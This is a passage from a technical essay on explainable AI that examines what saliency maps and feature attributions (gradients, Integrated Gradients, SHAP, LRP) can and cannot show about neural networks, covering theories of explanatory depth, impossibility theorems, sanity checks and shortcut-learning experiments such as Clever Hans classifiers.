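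A rule also improves if it matters less how someone brings a change about, or what the background conditions are. Hitchcock and Woodward trace this last advantage to what they consider perhaps the most fundamental improvement, which is to turn a background condition into a variable. Galileo's law for a stone dropped near the Earth's surface is h = 4.9t², with the height in metres and the time in seconds. Newton's laws give

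h = k(M/R²)t²

where M and R are the planet's mass and radius and k is a constant. On Earth, k(M/R²) comes to 4.9. On Mars it is about 1.9, so a stone that falls 4.9 metres in one second here would need about 1.6 seconds there. Galileo's law gives no hint of this, because the planet doesn't appear in it.

An explanation can improve in one of these ways while getting worse in another, so depth is not a single scale. For example, an equation fitted to measurements of one kind of plant may predict its height better than a general theory of growth, but show less about what the height depends on.

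### Pigeons, shovels and fish

Buijsman turns these ideas into measures for explanations of AI, beginning with the example of a table that lists a network's output for every possible input. The table covers every case without error, but nobody would learn anything from reading it, partly because its variables are single pixels.

#### Abstract, but specific

A pigeon has learned to peck at anything red, and it pecks at a scarlet card. "Because the card was red" is a better explanation than "because the card was scarlet", since it also explains why the pigeon pecks at crimson cards. "Red" is the more abstract variable because scarlet is only one shade of red.

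In Buijsman's example, a classifier labelled a photograph of a dragonfly on a yellow shovel "banana". It gave the right label when the shovel was red or blue instead. We could explain the mistake by saying that certain pixels were yellow, that there was a yellow shovel, or that the picture was mostly yellow. Buijsman prefers the last and most abstract explanation, because the classifier would presumably make the same mistake with other mostly yellow pictures. That is a reasonable guess, but the results with the red and blue shovels fit the "yellow shovel" explanation just as well. To tell which of the two is right, someone would have to test the classifier on a picture filled with another yellow object, such as a raincoat.

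An explanation can be too abstract. If "something stimulating" means a red object, food, a tickle on the chin or an electrical signal to the brain, all of which make the pigeon peck, then "because of something stimulating" covers more pecks than "because of something red" but explains this one less well. Buijsman therefore also requires specificity, an idea taken from the philosopher Thomas Blanchard. While the card is red, adding or removing food makes no difference to the pecking, so the explanation should leave food out. Specificity does not favor "scarlet" over "red", because the shades of red are not independent in this way. A card cannot be made crimson and stay scarlet. Buijsman recommends choosing the more specific explanation and, between equally specific ones, the more abstract.

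#### Breadth, and a disagreement about it

Anglers prize the tench, so photographs of the fish usually show someone holding it. A classifier trained on such photographs learned to recognise tench by the holder's fingers. The fingers are a shortcut, a feature that predicts the answer in the training data but not reliably elsewhere.

The classifier's reliance on fingers explains a good deal, including why it would label other hand-held fish as tench. Buijsman's broader explanation is that an irrelevant feature was correlated with the label in the training data, and relying on it was the easiest way to improve accuracy. The same explanation fits a hiring system that rejects women's applications for engineering jobs. For Buijsman, applying to more models is one way an explanation can be deeper.

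Hitchcock and Woodward, whose work Buijsman builds on, reject breadth of this kind. They compare a nerve circuit found in both snails and humans with one found in a single species of snail. The rules for the shared circuit apply to more animals, but that doesn't make them deeper. Likewise, a law that combines Galileo's with one about gases covers more things but explains a falling stone no better. By the same reasoning, the hiring system should be irrelevant to the tench.

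The broader explanation of the tench classifier is still deeper by their standard, but for a different reason. It treats the training data as a variable instead of a background condition, much as Newton's laws do with the planet. This lets us predict that the classifier would rely less on fingers if more of the training photographs showed tench without them. Buijsman gives this reason too. The explanation also fits other models, which suggests that the variable matters, but the depth comes from including the variable.

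#### Accuracy and contrast

Accuracy is the most familiar measure. For a network, we can calculate it as the average squared difference between the rule's predictions and the network's actual outputs. A rule may be right about one case and wrong about similar ones. Buijsman supposes that only low-density cholesterol causes heart disease. The rule "high cholesterol causes heart disease" then works for a patient with a lot of low-density cholesterol, but fails for one whose cholesterol is all high-density. Accuracy still has to be weighed against the other measures, and a small decision tree may explain more than a larger, slightly more accurate one.

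An explanation also needs a contrast, the alternative in "why this rather than that?" Buijsman gives the full form as "X_A rather than X_C explains y_A rather than y_C". The contrast determines which variables matter. The color yellow is a good answer to why the classifier answered "banana" rather than "shovel", but it doesn't help explain why it answered "banana" rather than "lemon". For that, we would have to look at something like shape. The contrast "rather than not a banana" is too vague to determine which variables matter.

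Many attribution methods don't make clear what they compare the output with. Some use the model's average output, whether or not the user cares about the average. Integrated Gradients uses an explicit baseline, such as a black image, but few people who ask why a model classified a photograph as a banana want to know how the photograph differs from a black image.

### Why a map falls short

Buijsman argues that saliency maps are not full explanations on this account. They show which pixels are relevant but not why, and they show neither an alternative input nor the output it would produce. Páez makes the same criticism and adds that users struggle to predict a network's outputs for new images from these maps.

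Buijsman does not conclude that the maps are useless. If a map for "tank" is bright over the sky, something is probably wrong with the classifier, and an engineer can start looking for the fault without a full explanation. Diagnosis requires less of the map than explanation does, although the map still has to be accurate about the sky's influence on the classifier.

The verdict is slightly too strict for one kind of map. A gradient that keeps its plus and minus signs, together with the score, gives a rule for small changes dᵢ to the pixels:

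S(x + d) ≈ S(x) + Σ (∂S/∂xᵢ) dᵢ

This has the same form as the plant equation, with a coefficient for every pixel. Where the gradient isn't zero, it correctly predicts slightly different scores for slightly different images, so it meets Woodward's minimum for an explanation of the score. But the explanation is very shallow, because its variables are pixels and its range may be tiny. For the saturated "either" detector, it wrongly predicts that removing both inputs would change nothing.

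Saliency maps usually leave out the signs, so they don't show whether brightening a pixel would raise or lower the score. And if the question is why the label was "banana", a rule for how small pixel changes affect the score doesn't provide a case with a different label, because ordinary small changes mostly leave the label as it is.

### What the viewer brings

Buijsman allows that people who look at a map may be able to supply the missing rule themselves, using what they already know about the world. If a map highlights the fingers in picture after picture, someone may remember that anglers like to pose with tench, and then easily work out the right explanation.

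In *Put it to the Test*, Boge and Mosig (2025) argue that the output of an XAI method, combined with background knowledge, can lead to an explanatory hypothesis. They insist that the hypothesis must then be tested, or it remains a "just so" story, like a tale about the purpose of an animal's trait that no evidence could refute. Their main example is scurvy. The British navy began issuing lemons to all its sailors in 1797, but unexplained failures continued for more than a century because people boiled the juice, stored it in copper or replaced the lemons with West Indian limes. The explanation that citrus juice cures scurvy relied on the wrong variable, and the discovery of vitamin C supplied the right one and accounted for the failures.

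To compare rival hypotheses, Boge and Mosig use a measure of how well a hypothesis H explains a new piece of evidence E, given what we already know:

power = [P(H | E) − P(H | not E)] / [P(H | E) + P(H | not E)]

P(H | E) is the probability of H if E occurs. The measure runs from −1 to 1, and 0 means H has no bearing on E.

For example, one hypothesis about a Pong agent is that it depends on seeing the opponent's paddle, and a rival is that it needs only the ball. Ordinary play fits both, since the paddle and the ball are almost always at the same height. Suppose the hypotheses are equally likely at first, and that hiding the paddle has a 95% chance of making the agent's play collapse under the paddle hypothesis and a 5% chance under the rival (the figures are invented). The probability of the paddle hypothesis then rises from 50% to 95% if play collapses and falls to 5% if it doesn't. The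 hypothesis's power to explain a collapse is therefore 0.9.

The saliency map highlights the ball and both paddles. A viewer who would expect roughly this map under either hypothesis has to leave both at 50%, so the power is 0. Viewers usually favor one hypothesis because they know that good table tennis players watch the ball. A map and background knowledge together can therefore supply a rule, but in Pong the background knowledge made the wrong rule seem natural.

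### Learning about the world from an opaque network

Scientists who use networks to study other things, such as diseases or the weather, may not need a deep explanation of the network. In *Understanding from Machine Learning Models* (2022), Sullivan argues that the main obstacle is "link uncertainty", a lack of evidence connecting the model to the phenomenon, rather than the model's opacity. Sullivan compares networks with Thomas Schelling's model of segregation, a simulation in which people move house when too few of their neighbours belong to their own group. Whether the simulation explains real segregation depends on whether real people choose homes this way, and hardly at all on how a programmer implements it. For networks, Sullivan thinks that knowing how a model was trained and tested, with some help from saliency maps, gives scientists enough of the general picture.

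According to Boge and Mosig, Tim Räz and Claus Beisbart think Sullivan's claim holds for a weak notion of understanding but fails if we want to know why something happens. The comparison with Schelling's simulation is also weaker than it looks, because people chose the simulation's rule and can state it in a sentence, while nobody chose the rule in a trained network or can easily state it.

Räz and Beisbart do not think saliency maps supply the missing depth. A gradient map is only a local, linear approximation of the network, and the map for a similar-looking image may be quite different. Building a general picture would take a huge number of reliable maps. Their reliability is disputed because some methods produce nearly the same map after researchers scramble the network's weights.

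AlphaFold2, a network that predicts the shapes of proteins, is a hard case for Sullivan. Boge and Mosig point out that it is closely linked to a large body of good evidence, including about 170,000 known structures, but its predictions do not reveal how a protein folds. The debate has since turned to what kind of model a network is. Sullivan's *Do ML models represent their targets?* treats networks as highly idealised toy models. *Uncertainties about Link Uncertainty* (Jensen 2026) examines the idea that networks show only how a phenomenon might arise until evidence ties them to the world.

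Even if Sullivan is right, that doesn't make saliency maps deeper explanations of networks. A scientist who mainly wants to understand skin cancer may need only a rough idea of what a network relies on, but that idea must be correct. For example, a scientist would learn little about tench from a network that identifies them by the fingers in the photos.

In *Digging deeper with deep learning?* (2025), Beisbart asks what it would take for a network's prediction to give a scientist an explanation. Suppose a network correctly predicts a thunderstorm. To understand from the prediction why the storm occurred, the scientist would have to know that the network's workings contain an explanation, for example in terms of laws, causes or a mechanism. The scientist would also need good reason to accept the explanation and be able to reason with it. Beisbart thinks the first condition usually isn't met,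 because nobody knows whether the network contains an explanation.

In one apparent exception, researchers recovered Newton's law of gravitation from a network trained on the orbits of the planets, but they had built Newton's second and third laws of motion into its design. Beisbart calls this "explanation in, explanation out" and argues that an informative higher-level description of what the network does with its input is missing. Beisbart is writing about science, but this point is close to Buijsman's demand for more abstract variables. Beisbart also accepts that scientists can learn about causes by running a network on many altered inputs, provided that the network tracks the real connections and no important cause is missing from the data.

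### Purpose and mechanism

How deep an explanation needs to go depends partly on who wants it. Páez would stop trying to define "explanation" in AI and ask instead whether people understand a system well enough to use it, which might mean predicting, repairing or even gaming it. On this view, a simplified model of the network can be wrong in its details and still "true enough" for the purpose.

The audience affects which question an explanation should answer, but not which answer is correct. An engineer and a patient will want different contrasts and tolerate different amounts of error. If a defendant asked what a model for predicting rearrest would have predicted for someone of another race with the same age and record, Rudin's stand-in for that model would give the wrong answer, because it uses race and the original does not.

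In *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025) agree that the best explanation depends on the interpreter's concepts and goals, but they set a much stricter standard. Mechanistic interpretability is the attempt to work out the procedures inside a trained network. For them, an explanation belongs to this field only if it concerns the network itself rather than the software around it, refers to things that really exist in the network, traces the causes from input to output without gaps, and could turn out to be false. They also distinguish behavioural faithfulness, where an explanation leads to the same outputs as the network, from explanatory faithfulness, where its intermediate steps also match the network's activations, layer by layer.

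For example, the rule "the output is 1 if at least one input is fully present" is true of the "either" detector however it is wired. But in the version that subtracts one hidden unit from another, setting the subtracted unit to 0 raises the output at (1, 1) from 1 to 2. You can't predict this change from the rule, and the other version has no such unit.

Woodward's account allows both kinds of explanation, because a hidden unit is another variable that someone can intervene on. Hitchcock and Woodward likewise accept that adding intermediate causes improves an explanation, though in a different way from widening the range of a rule. A person may be able to predict how a classifier will treat new photographs without knowing about its hidden units, but needs to know about them to edit the network.

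### A checklist

Four questions apply to any explanation of a network, whether it comes as a map, a rule or an account of the inner units.

- Which variables does it use? They may be pixels, objects, concepts or hidden units. They should be abstract enough to cover similar cases, and specific enough to leave out whatever makes no difference.
- For what range of cases does it hold? The cases that count are changes to this network's input, its inner workings or its training data, starting with those close to the actual case.
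- How accurate is it when someone makes those changes and compares the results with the prediction?
- What is the contrast? The explanation should make clear which other output it has in mind, and which change would have produced it.

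## What can be inferred about a network from a saliency map

A saliency map describes one input, but its readers usually want to know how the network would treat other inputs. A loan applicant wants to know whether a higher income would help, and an engineer wants to know whether a classifier would still recognise a tench if the fingers holding it were removed from the photo. A map supports an answer to such a question only if networks for which that answer is false would have produced a different map.

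### How far a gradient reaches

If the derivative of the score with respect to a pixel is positive, a small enough increase in that pixel is certain to raise the score. But the gradient alone doesn't determine how small the increase must be.

Consider a model h with a single input x, and suppose the actual input is x = 1:

h(x) = 3x for x up to 0.5, and h(x) = 2 − x after that

At x = 1 the slope is −1, so lowering x should raise the output. It does at first, from 1 to a peak of 1.5 at x = 0.5, but below that the output falls. At x = 0.2 it is 0.6, while the gradient at x = 1 predicts 1.8. The gradient at x = 1 would be the same if the peak were at x = 0.999. In an ordinary image file a pixel has 256 levels of brightness, so even the smallest change, about 0.004 on a scale from 0 to 1, could be too large for the gradient to predict its effect.

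### One attribution, opposite behaviour

Integrated Gradients and Shapley values take account of larger changes, but they don't fill this gap. Both h and the simpler model f(x) = x output 0 at a baseline of 0 and 1 at an input of 1. A complete method has to divide the change in output, which is 1, among the features. Since x is the only feature, every complete method gives it an attribution of 1 in both models. Yet if x drops from 1 to 0.9, the output of f falls to 0.9 and the output of h rises to 1.1.

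Suppose x is the length of the loan someone requests, and the output is an approval score. An attribution of 1 looks like a reason to request a longer loan next time. That is good advice if the bank uses f but bad advice if it uses h. Advice about what to change to get a different decision is called algorithmic recourse.

The attribution doesn't show whether x matters near the input either. In a saturated model, whose output climbs to 1 by x = 0.5 and then stays flat, x also gets an attribution of 1. In the model |2x − 1|, x gets an attribution of 0 because the output is 1 at both ends, although the slope at the input is 2. All of these attributions correctly measure the change in output between the baseline and the input.

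The signed gradient is 1 for f and −1 for h, so it does distinguish them. A gradient map that shows only absolute values is 1 for both.

### The impossibility theorem

Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues proved in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (2022) that this problem is general. Their theorem covers every attribution method that is complete and linear. Completeness, extended here to allow multiple baselines, requires the attributions to add up to the output at x minus the average output over the baselines. Linearity means that if one model is the sum of others, its attributions are the sums of theirs. Integrated Gradients has both properties, and so does SHAP, the most widely used way of computing Shapley values.

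The proof needs linearity only for models that add up a separate function gⱼ of each feature. Each feature then gets the attribution that its own function would earn alone, and by completeness this is

φⱼ = gⱼ(xⱼ) − average of gⱼ over the baselines

The theorem models reading a map as a hypothesis test between two claims about how the model behaves within a distance δ of the input. For example, H₀ might be that raising a feature raises the output, and H₁ that raising it lowers the output. A test is any procedure, possibly randomized, that uses the attributions to decide whether to reject H₀. Its specificity is the lowest probability, across all models satisfying H₀, that it correctly keeps H₀. Its sensitivity is the lowest probability, across all models satisfying H₁, that it correctly rejects H₀. A perfect test would score 1 on both.

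People can also guess without looking at the map. If they reject H₀ at random 10% of the time, their specificity is 90% and their sensitivity is 10%. Sensitivity and specificity add up to 100% whatever rate they choose.

There are two assumptions. At least some of the baselines must lie outside the neighbourhood of the input, as a black baseline does for any pixel that is brighter than δ. And the class of possible models must be moderately rich, so that it is possible to keep a model's behaviour near the input and change it elsewhere. Piecewise linear functions with a few bends to spare are rich enough, and ordinary neural networks can compute them. The conclusion, Theorem 3.3, is that for every complete and linear method, and every test based on its attributions,

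specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity

No test can therefore guarantee a better result than guessing. For example, if a test keeps H₀ at least 90% of the time for every model that satisfies H₀, then for some model that satisfies H₁, it rejects H₀ at most 10% of the time.

The proof follows the same steps as the comparison of f and h. For a model that satisfies H₀ near the input, the attribution for feature j is gⱼ(xⱼ) minus an average that depends partly on baselines outside the neighbourhood. By raising or lowering gⱼ there, we can give the attribution any value without changing the model's behaviour near the input. We can give a model that satisfies H₁ the same attribution in the same way. Because the attributions are identical, the test rejects H₀ with the same probability p for both models. Its specificity is then at most 1 − p and its sensitivity at most p.

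### What the theorem leaves open

Some later papers misstate the result. Sarpong and Commey describe it as a proof that no method can meet a short list of reasonable requirements at once. Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026), in *The Attribution Impossibility*, write that completeness and linearity cannot coexist. But Integrated Gradients and SHAP have both properties. The theorem assumes these properties and limits what anyone can infer from attributions that have them.

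The theorem doesn't cover the gradient, because the gradient isn't complete. The gradient correctly describes the effects of infinitesimal changes, but for larger changes it fails in a different way from complete methods, as h shows.

The theorem is also a worst-case result over models, so it shows that misleading models exist in the class, but not that training tends to produce them. Networks with a sharp peak just beside every photograph might be rare, in which case attributions would usually point in the right direction. Bilodeau and colleagues therefore also tested networks trained on eight datasets, and found that SHAP and Integrated Gradients often did little better than guessing at tasks such as recourse. Eight datasets are too few to show how common the problem is in general, but the results show that it occurs in trained networks as well as in functions constructed for a proof.

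Finally, the theorem doesn't apply to the sum of the attributions, so someone who only wants to know how much the network's output differs between the input and the baseline can still rely on that sum.

### Assumptions that restore inference

One remedy for misleading models is to rule them out. In *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?*, Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2025) worked out which restrictions on the possible models are enough to make an explanation informative. They start with all the models that the user considers possible and that match the actual model's output at the input, then keep only those that would also receive the same explanation. The explanation is informative if the remaining models can produce a more limited range of outputs than the original group on a random sample of other inputs. Otherwise, the user learns nothing about the model's outputs on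 those inputs beyond what they could infer from the prediction alone.

By this standard, the gradient is uninformative if the model can be any differentiable function. Bending such a function in a tiny region around the input can give it any gradient there without changing any of its outputs on the sample. Limiting how steep the function can be doesn't help, but also limiting how quickly its slope can change makes the gradient informative.

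A short calculation shows what such a limit is worth. Suppose the slope at the input is s and changes by at most β per unit of x. Then for a change of size d,

|actual change in output − s·d| ≤ βd²/2

so the gradient has the right sign for every change smaller than 2|s|/β. With s = 1 and β = 4, it is reliable for changes of up to 0.5. The same limit helps a complete attribution. If the one feature of a model moves a distance D from the baseline and receives the attribution A, its average slope along the way is A/D, and the slope at the input can differ from that by at most βD/2. For f and h, where A and D are both 1, a limit below 2 would guarantee that the output rises at the input. It would rule out h, whose slope jumps from 3 to −1 in an instant.

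The formula also favours baselines close to the input. *On the notion of missingness for path attribution explainability methods* (2025) contains a related result for medical data, where the ideal baseline is the same patient without the disease. If the slope can't change too quickly, a baseline closer to that ideal has a tighter bound on its error. A tighter bound doesn't guarantee a smaller error, and researchers must first construct the healthy version of the patient.

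Günther and colleagues studied SHAP on decision trees and found that it is informative if there is a fixed maximum on the number of tests a tree can apply before it reaches an answer, but not if that number is unlimited. They suspect that a model can have useful explanations of this kind at every input only if it is already simple, and they prove one version of this for tabular data. They leave images for later work. Image networks built from piecewise linear units have slopes that jump, as h does, so the limit on curvature doesn't hold exactly for them, but a gradient known to be stable around the input can serve instead. An explanation counts as informative if it rules something out, which may be much less than the user needs.

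#### When a low score shows that a feature is unused

Scientists often discard a feature if the average size of its SHAP values over a dataset is close to zero, but the model may still depend on that feature. *How to safely discard features based on aggregate SHAP values* (Bhattacharjee, Frohnapfel and von Luxburg, 2025) gives an example in which the data lie on a ring in two dimensions. The first feature has a SHAP value of exactly 0 at every point of the ring, although the model's output clearly depends on it. This happens because SHAP evaluates the model on combinations of feature values that lie off the ring, and the model's outputs there cancel the effect.

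Their remedy is to shuffle each column of the data table independently before computing the values, so that the combinations off the ring count as well. If a feature's SHAP value is 0 at every point that the shuffling can produce, the model really does ignore the feature. If the average is merely small, at most ε, and the outputs lie between 0 and 1, then some model that doesn't use the feature at all satisfies

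average squared difference from the original model < d²ε

where d is the number of features. A version of this also holds for KernelSHAP, the usual approximation.

For a Pong agent that takes five object positions as input, d² is 25, and an average SHAP value of 0.0004 would keep the squared difference below 0.01. A result like this could show that an agent ignores the ball. For a frame of 6,400 pixels, d² is about 41 million, and the average would have to be below roughly 0.00000002 for the bound to rule anything out. The average is also taken over shuffled data. In Pong, the ball and the opponent's paddle are almost always level, but in most shuffled frames they are not, so the error could be small on average over shuffled frames but large in actual play.

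### Several maps, or more exact ones

Günther and colleagues show that collecting more maps doesn't strengthen a weak inference for rich classes of models. If one explanation is uninformative, so is any finite number of them, because each can be satisfied by altering the model in a separate tiny region. This result doesn't apply to the guarantee about shuffled data, which relies on an average over the whole distribution, whereas Günther and colleagues ask what a finite set of explanations excludes with certainty. They mention conclusions that hold only with high probability as a question for future research.

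Agreement between methods is weak evidence too. All complete methods give f and h an attribution of 1, and they would do so however h behaved between 0 and 1. *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method* (2026) found something similar inside a trained network. The experiment scored internal features that a second network had extracted from the activations, then compared the scores with the effects of changing those features. In one part of the experiment, the scores from SHAP, Integrated Gradients and a third method had correlations of 0.42 to 0.80 with one another, but all three corresponded poorly to those effects.

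*Verified SHAP* (2026) uses methods from formal verification to compute provable bounds on a network's exact SHAP values, which removes the sampling error. This does not resolve the difficulty, because the attribution of 1 for f and h was already exact.

Retraining causes a separate problem for anyone who wants to draw conclusions about the data rather than one network. When two features are strongly correlated, a network can learn to rely on either. Caraker and colleagues prove that no ranking of such features can be faithful to each model, stay the same after retraining and avoid ties. Of the 77 public datasets they surveyed, 68% had rankings that were unstable in this way. A bank might tell a rejected applicant that income was the main reason, then name the ratio of debt to income instead after retraining on the same data. Averaging the attributions of 25 or more models brought the rate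 of reversals below 1%, but left some features tied. Such an average describes what training tends to produce, so it may not explain the decision of the single model that rejected the applicant.

### Asking the network directly

Bilodeau and colleagues recommend deciding exactly what one wants to know and then running the model on inputs chosen to find it out. They report that once the task is defined, simple repeated evaluations can outperform many attribution methods that are more complex. To find out whether a slightly shorter loan would have a better chance, one computes the output at x = 0.9. The result is 0.9 for f and 1.1 for h, so one run of either model is enough to show whether that change would help. Integrated Gradients would need at least 20 runs and still would not show this.

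In *Rethinking Explainable Machine Learning as Applied Statistics*, Bordt, Raidl and von Luxburg (2024) regard an attribution as a statistic, a short summary of a complicated function, much as an average summarises a dataset. A statistic is useful only if people know which question it answers, which is a reason to start with the question. Even p-values, whose meaning is well defined, are often misread. People expect attributions to show which features are "important", but each method defines that word differently. A counterfactual explanation answers a clear question by giving a changed input that receives a different label, but the answer applies only to the original input.

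When an image can be changed in too many ways to test them all, one can test a random sample. If at least 5% of the possible changes would alter the network's label, the probability that 59 random tries all miss them is at most 0.95⁵⁹, or just under 5%, however many pixels the image has. The result applies only to the set of changes sampled from, and it doesn't rule out label-altering changes that make up less than 5% of that set.

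A saliency map can still help by suggesting what to test. In *Probabilistic Stability Guarantees for Feature Attributions*, Jin, Xue and colleagues (2025) use sampling to check attributions from any method. They keep the features that the attribution selects, add random others, and estimate, with a known margin of error, how often the prediction stays the same. This can show that the selected pixels are usually enough for the prediction, whichever others are added.

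In applications where even rare exceptions are unacceptable, a program called a verifier can try to prove that no permitted change alters the label. De Palma, Dolcetti and Urban (2025), in *Faster Verified Explanations for Neural Networks*, use one to sort an image's pixels into invariants, counterfactuals and unknowns. The verifier tests one pixel at a time, letting it and the invariants found so far vary by a set amount while the rest stay fixed. If it proves that the label can't change, the pixel is an invariant. If it finds a change that alters the label, the pixel is a counterfactual. If it runs out of time, the pixel is an unknown. At the end, all the invariants can vary at once within the set amount without changing the label, as long as the other pixels keep their values.

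De Palma and colleagues applied this to a picture of a handwritten digit and a network with about 230,000 piecewise linear units, letting brightness vary by up to 0.25. Under an older definition, which treats every unresolved pixel as part of the explanation, the explanation covered a large part of the picture. The counterfactual pixels alone covered a small area and showed how the digit could turn into another one. The time a verifier needs for such proofs can grow exponentially with the size of the network. The large networks in these experiments had been trained to resist small changes, which makes the proofs easier. With ordinary networks of the same size, many more pixels would probably remain unresolved.

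A verifier can prove that a feature is an "invariant" even though the network uses it, if another feature serves as a backup. Suppose the "either" detector answers "yes" when its output is above 0.5, and the verifier may lower each input all the way to 0. The verifier releases x₁ first and classes it as an invariant, because the answer stays "yes" while x₂ is still present. It then releases x₂ as well and classes it as a counterfactual, because the answer can now change. In the opposite order the two labels would be swapped, although the detector treats the inputs identically. "Invariant" therefore means that the network can do without the feature while the fixed features stay as they are.

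## Whether saliency maps show what a network has learned

The impossibility theorem does not establish how often attributions mislead people about the networks they train in practice. Researchers test this by making saliency maps for networks when they already know what the network relies on, either because they trained it to rely on a particular feature or because they identified the feature by altering the images.

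### The horse classifier and the source tag

*Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn* (Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues, 2019) describes the best-known success of saliency maps. The researchers compared two models that both recognised horses very well in PASCAL VOC 2007, a collection of 9,963 photographs. One was a deep network, and the other was a Fisher vector classifier, an older kind of model that summarises small patches of an image in a long list of statistics. The researchers made saliency maps for both with layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP). The deep network's map was brightest on the horse and rider, while the Fisher vector classifier's was brightest in the lower left corner, where a small tag gave the source of the photograph. Nobody had noticed that about a fifth of the horse photographs had such a tag.

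The researchers then cut the tag out of the photographs, which clearly weakened the Fisher vector classifier's evidence for "horse" but hardly affected the deep network. When they pasted a tag onto a photograph of a Ferrari, the Fisher vector classifier's answer changed from "car" to "horse".

A model like this is nicknamed "Clever Hans", after a horse in Berlin that seemed to do arithmetic by tapping its hoof. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) describes how Pfungst explained the trick in 1911. Hans failed whenever the questioner didn't know the answer, so he must have been reading the questioner's posture. In both cases, an intervention showed what the answers depended on. The saliency map gave researchers the idea of intervening on the tag, which is very useful in a collection too large for anyone to look through.

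Some later work drew a stronger conclusion. *Towards Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2019) cites the tag as a case in which an explanation can expose a classifier's misbehaviour from a single test image. *How Much Can I Trust You?* (2020) reports training a deep network on the same photographs, finding the tag bright in its map, and taking this as confirmation that the network relied on the tag. That inference works only if the tag would have stayed dark in the map of a network that ignored it. The original study gives some support for this, since that study's deep network did not depend on the tag and its map did not single the tag out, but this is one comparison between two very different kinds of model.

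Lapuschkin and colleagues also grouped the deep network's maps automatically by similarity, and one group of maps, for aeroplane photographs, had bright borders. The network accepted only square images, so the researchers had padded the photographs at the edges, mostly with plain blue for aeroplanes. Changing the padding strongly affected the network's output. People had already inspected maps for all 20 classes by eye and missed this.

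### Scrambling the weights and the labels

If a map shows what a network has learned, then destroying what it has learned should change the map. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues tested this in two ways in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018). In the weight test, they replaced the network's weights with random numbers, layer by layer from the output down, and redrew the map at each stage. In the label test, they shuffled the labels of the training images and trained a new network until it had memorised more than 95% of them. Such a network does no better than chance on new images. If a map of a CT scan looked the same whether the network was trained on real diagnoses or randomly assigned ones, it could not explain how scans relate to diagnoses.

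Plain gradient maps and Grad-CAM maps changed substantially in both tests. Guided backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM, which multiplies a guided backpropagation map by a Grad-CAM map, failed. Their maps hardly changed in the weight test, however many layers the researchers scrambled. The maps also looked much like the output of an edge detector, a simple filter that marks sharp changes in brightness and involves no trained network. A crisp outline of a bird in such a map therefore mostly reflects the photograph.

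In the Integrated Gradients maps, the outline of the bird stayed visible through several rounds of scrambling, but the signs of the attributions became random almost immediately. With a black baseline, the method multiplies gradients by brightness, so even random gradients produce a recognisable picture.

Sundararajan and Taly (2018), in *A Note about: Local Explanation Methods*, had already objected to an earlier version of the study on these grounds. That version used handwritten digits, in which nearly 80% of the pixels are black. Those pixels get zero attribution from every network, so any two maps automatically agree about them. If two random maps share zeros at half of their pixels, their rank correlation exceeds 0.8. When Sundararajan and Taly left out the black pixels, the correlation between the maps of the trained and scrambled networks fell to about 0.4, the same as when the image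 is multiplied by random numbers. When they kept both the black pixels and the signs of the attributions, it fell to 0. So the attributions do depend on the weights, but a person looking at a map without signs may not be able to tell. Sundararajan and Taly accept that this is a problem, because people look at the pictures and not at the numbers.

#### What a pass or a failure means

Later critics found that a method's result on the weight test can be misleading, whether it passes or fails. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Yona and Greenfeld, 2021) attributes some failures to the test images. If a picture contains only a digit, a good map of a trained network will highlight the digit, but a good map of an untrained network may do so too. Yona and Greenfeld therefore combined pairs of photographs, such as an espresso beside a baboon, into images in which only the espresso determined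 the label. Maps of an untrained network marked both halves, while maps of the trained network marked only the espresso. Guided backpropagation showed this difference as well as the plain gradient did.

*Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks* (Binder, Weber and colleagues, 2022) proves that a common measure of similarity between images is lowest for maps of unrelated noise. A grainy method therefore does well in the weight test partly because it is grainy. Scrambling from the top also leaves the lower layers intact for most of the test. If those layers don't respond to the surface of a lake, no layer above them can, so a faithful map should leave the lake dark before and after scrambling. In a comparison based on blurring parts of the image, guided backpropagation and several versions of LRP matched the network's behaviour much better than the gradient methods that do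 well in the weight test.

Hedström, Weber and colleagues (2024), in *A Fresh Look at Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, proposed two repairs. One is to average each map over 50 noisy copies of the image before comparing it, so that grainy methods lose their advantage. This helped only a little. The largest gap in similarity between methods shrank from about 0.38 to 0.34 on one network and from about 0.50 to 0.46 on another. The other repair is to scramble every layer and measure how much more disordered the map becomes:

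rise = (entropy after − entropy before) / entropy before

Entropy here is low when most pixels have similar attributions and high when the attributions are spread evenly over many values. The researchers applied this version to ten methods, and none performed best on every network and dataset. Even with all the weights scrambled, no method produced maps with entropy as high as that of random maps.

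Researchers still use the weight test in 2026, but they expect less of it. Sarpong and Commey call it necessary but not sufficient, since a method can pass and still be useless for the task. The result can also depend on how similarity is measured. In *qZACH-ViT* (2026), one method's maps before and after scrambling had a cosine similarity of 0.963, which suggests they barely changed, but a rank correlation of −0.163, which suggests they changed almost completely. Smooth maps tend to have a high cosine similarity whatever they show. *Hidden Monotonicity* (2026) uses the test only as a complementary diagnostic and cites the objections of Binder and colleagues.

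Passing the test shows that the map depends on the network's weights. To reveal a suspected shortcut, the map must also differ between a network that uses the shortcut and an equally well-trained network that doesn't.

### One watermark in three roles

Clark, Oliveira and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Feature salience*. They took 4,800 photographs of cats and 4,800 of dogs and made three versions of the collection. In the confounded version, a translucent watermark appeared near the top of 80% of the dog photographs and 20% of the cat photographs, so it was evidence for "dog". In the balanced version, it appeared on half of the photographs of each animal, so it didn't help distinguish them. The last version had no watermarks. For each version, they trained networks on five random splits of the photographs, with five random starting points per split.

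The networks' AUROC was measured to check that the confounded ones had learned the shortcut. AUROC is the probability that a network gives a random dog a higher "dog" score than a random cat, so it is 1 for a perfect classifier and 0.5 for guessing. The confounded networks scored 0.92 on confounded test images, 0.86 on images without watermarks and 0.79 on balanced ones. The balanced networks scored about 0.89 on all three.

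The researchers then mapped every test photograph with and without the watermark. They used five attribution methods: Integrated Gradients, Gradient SHAP (a gradient-based approximation of Shapley values), two versions of LRP, and deconvolution, a close relative of guided backpropagation. For each map, they divided the average attribution of the watermark's pixels by the average across the whole image. If the methods detect shortcuts, this ratio should be much higher for the confounded networks than for the others.

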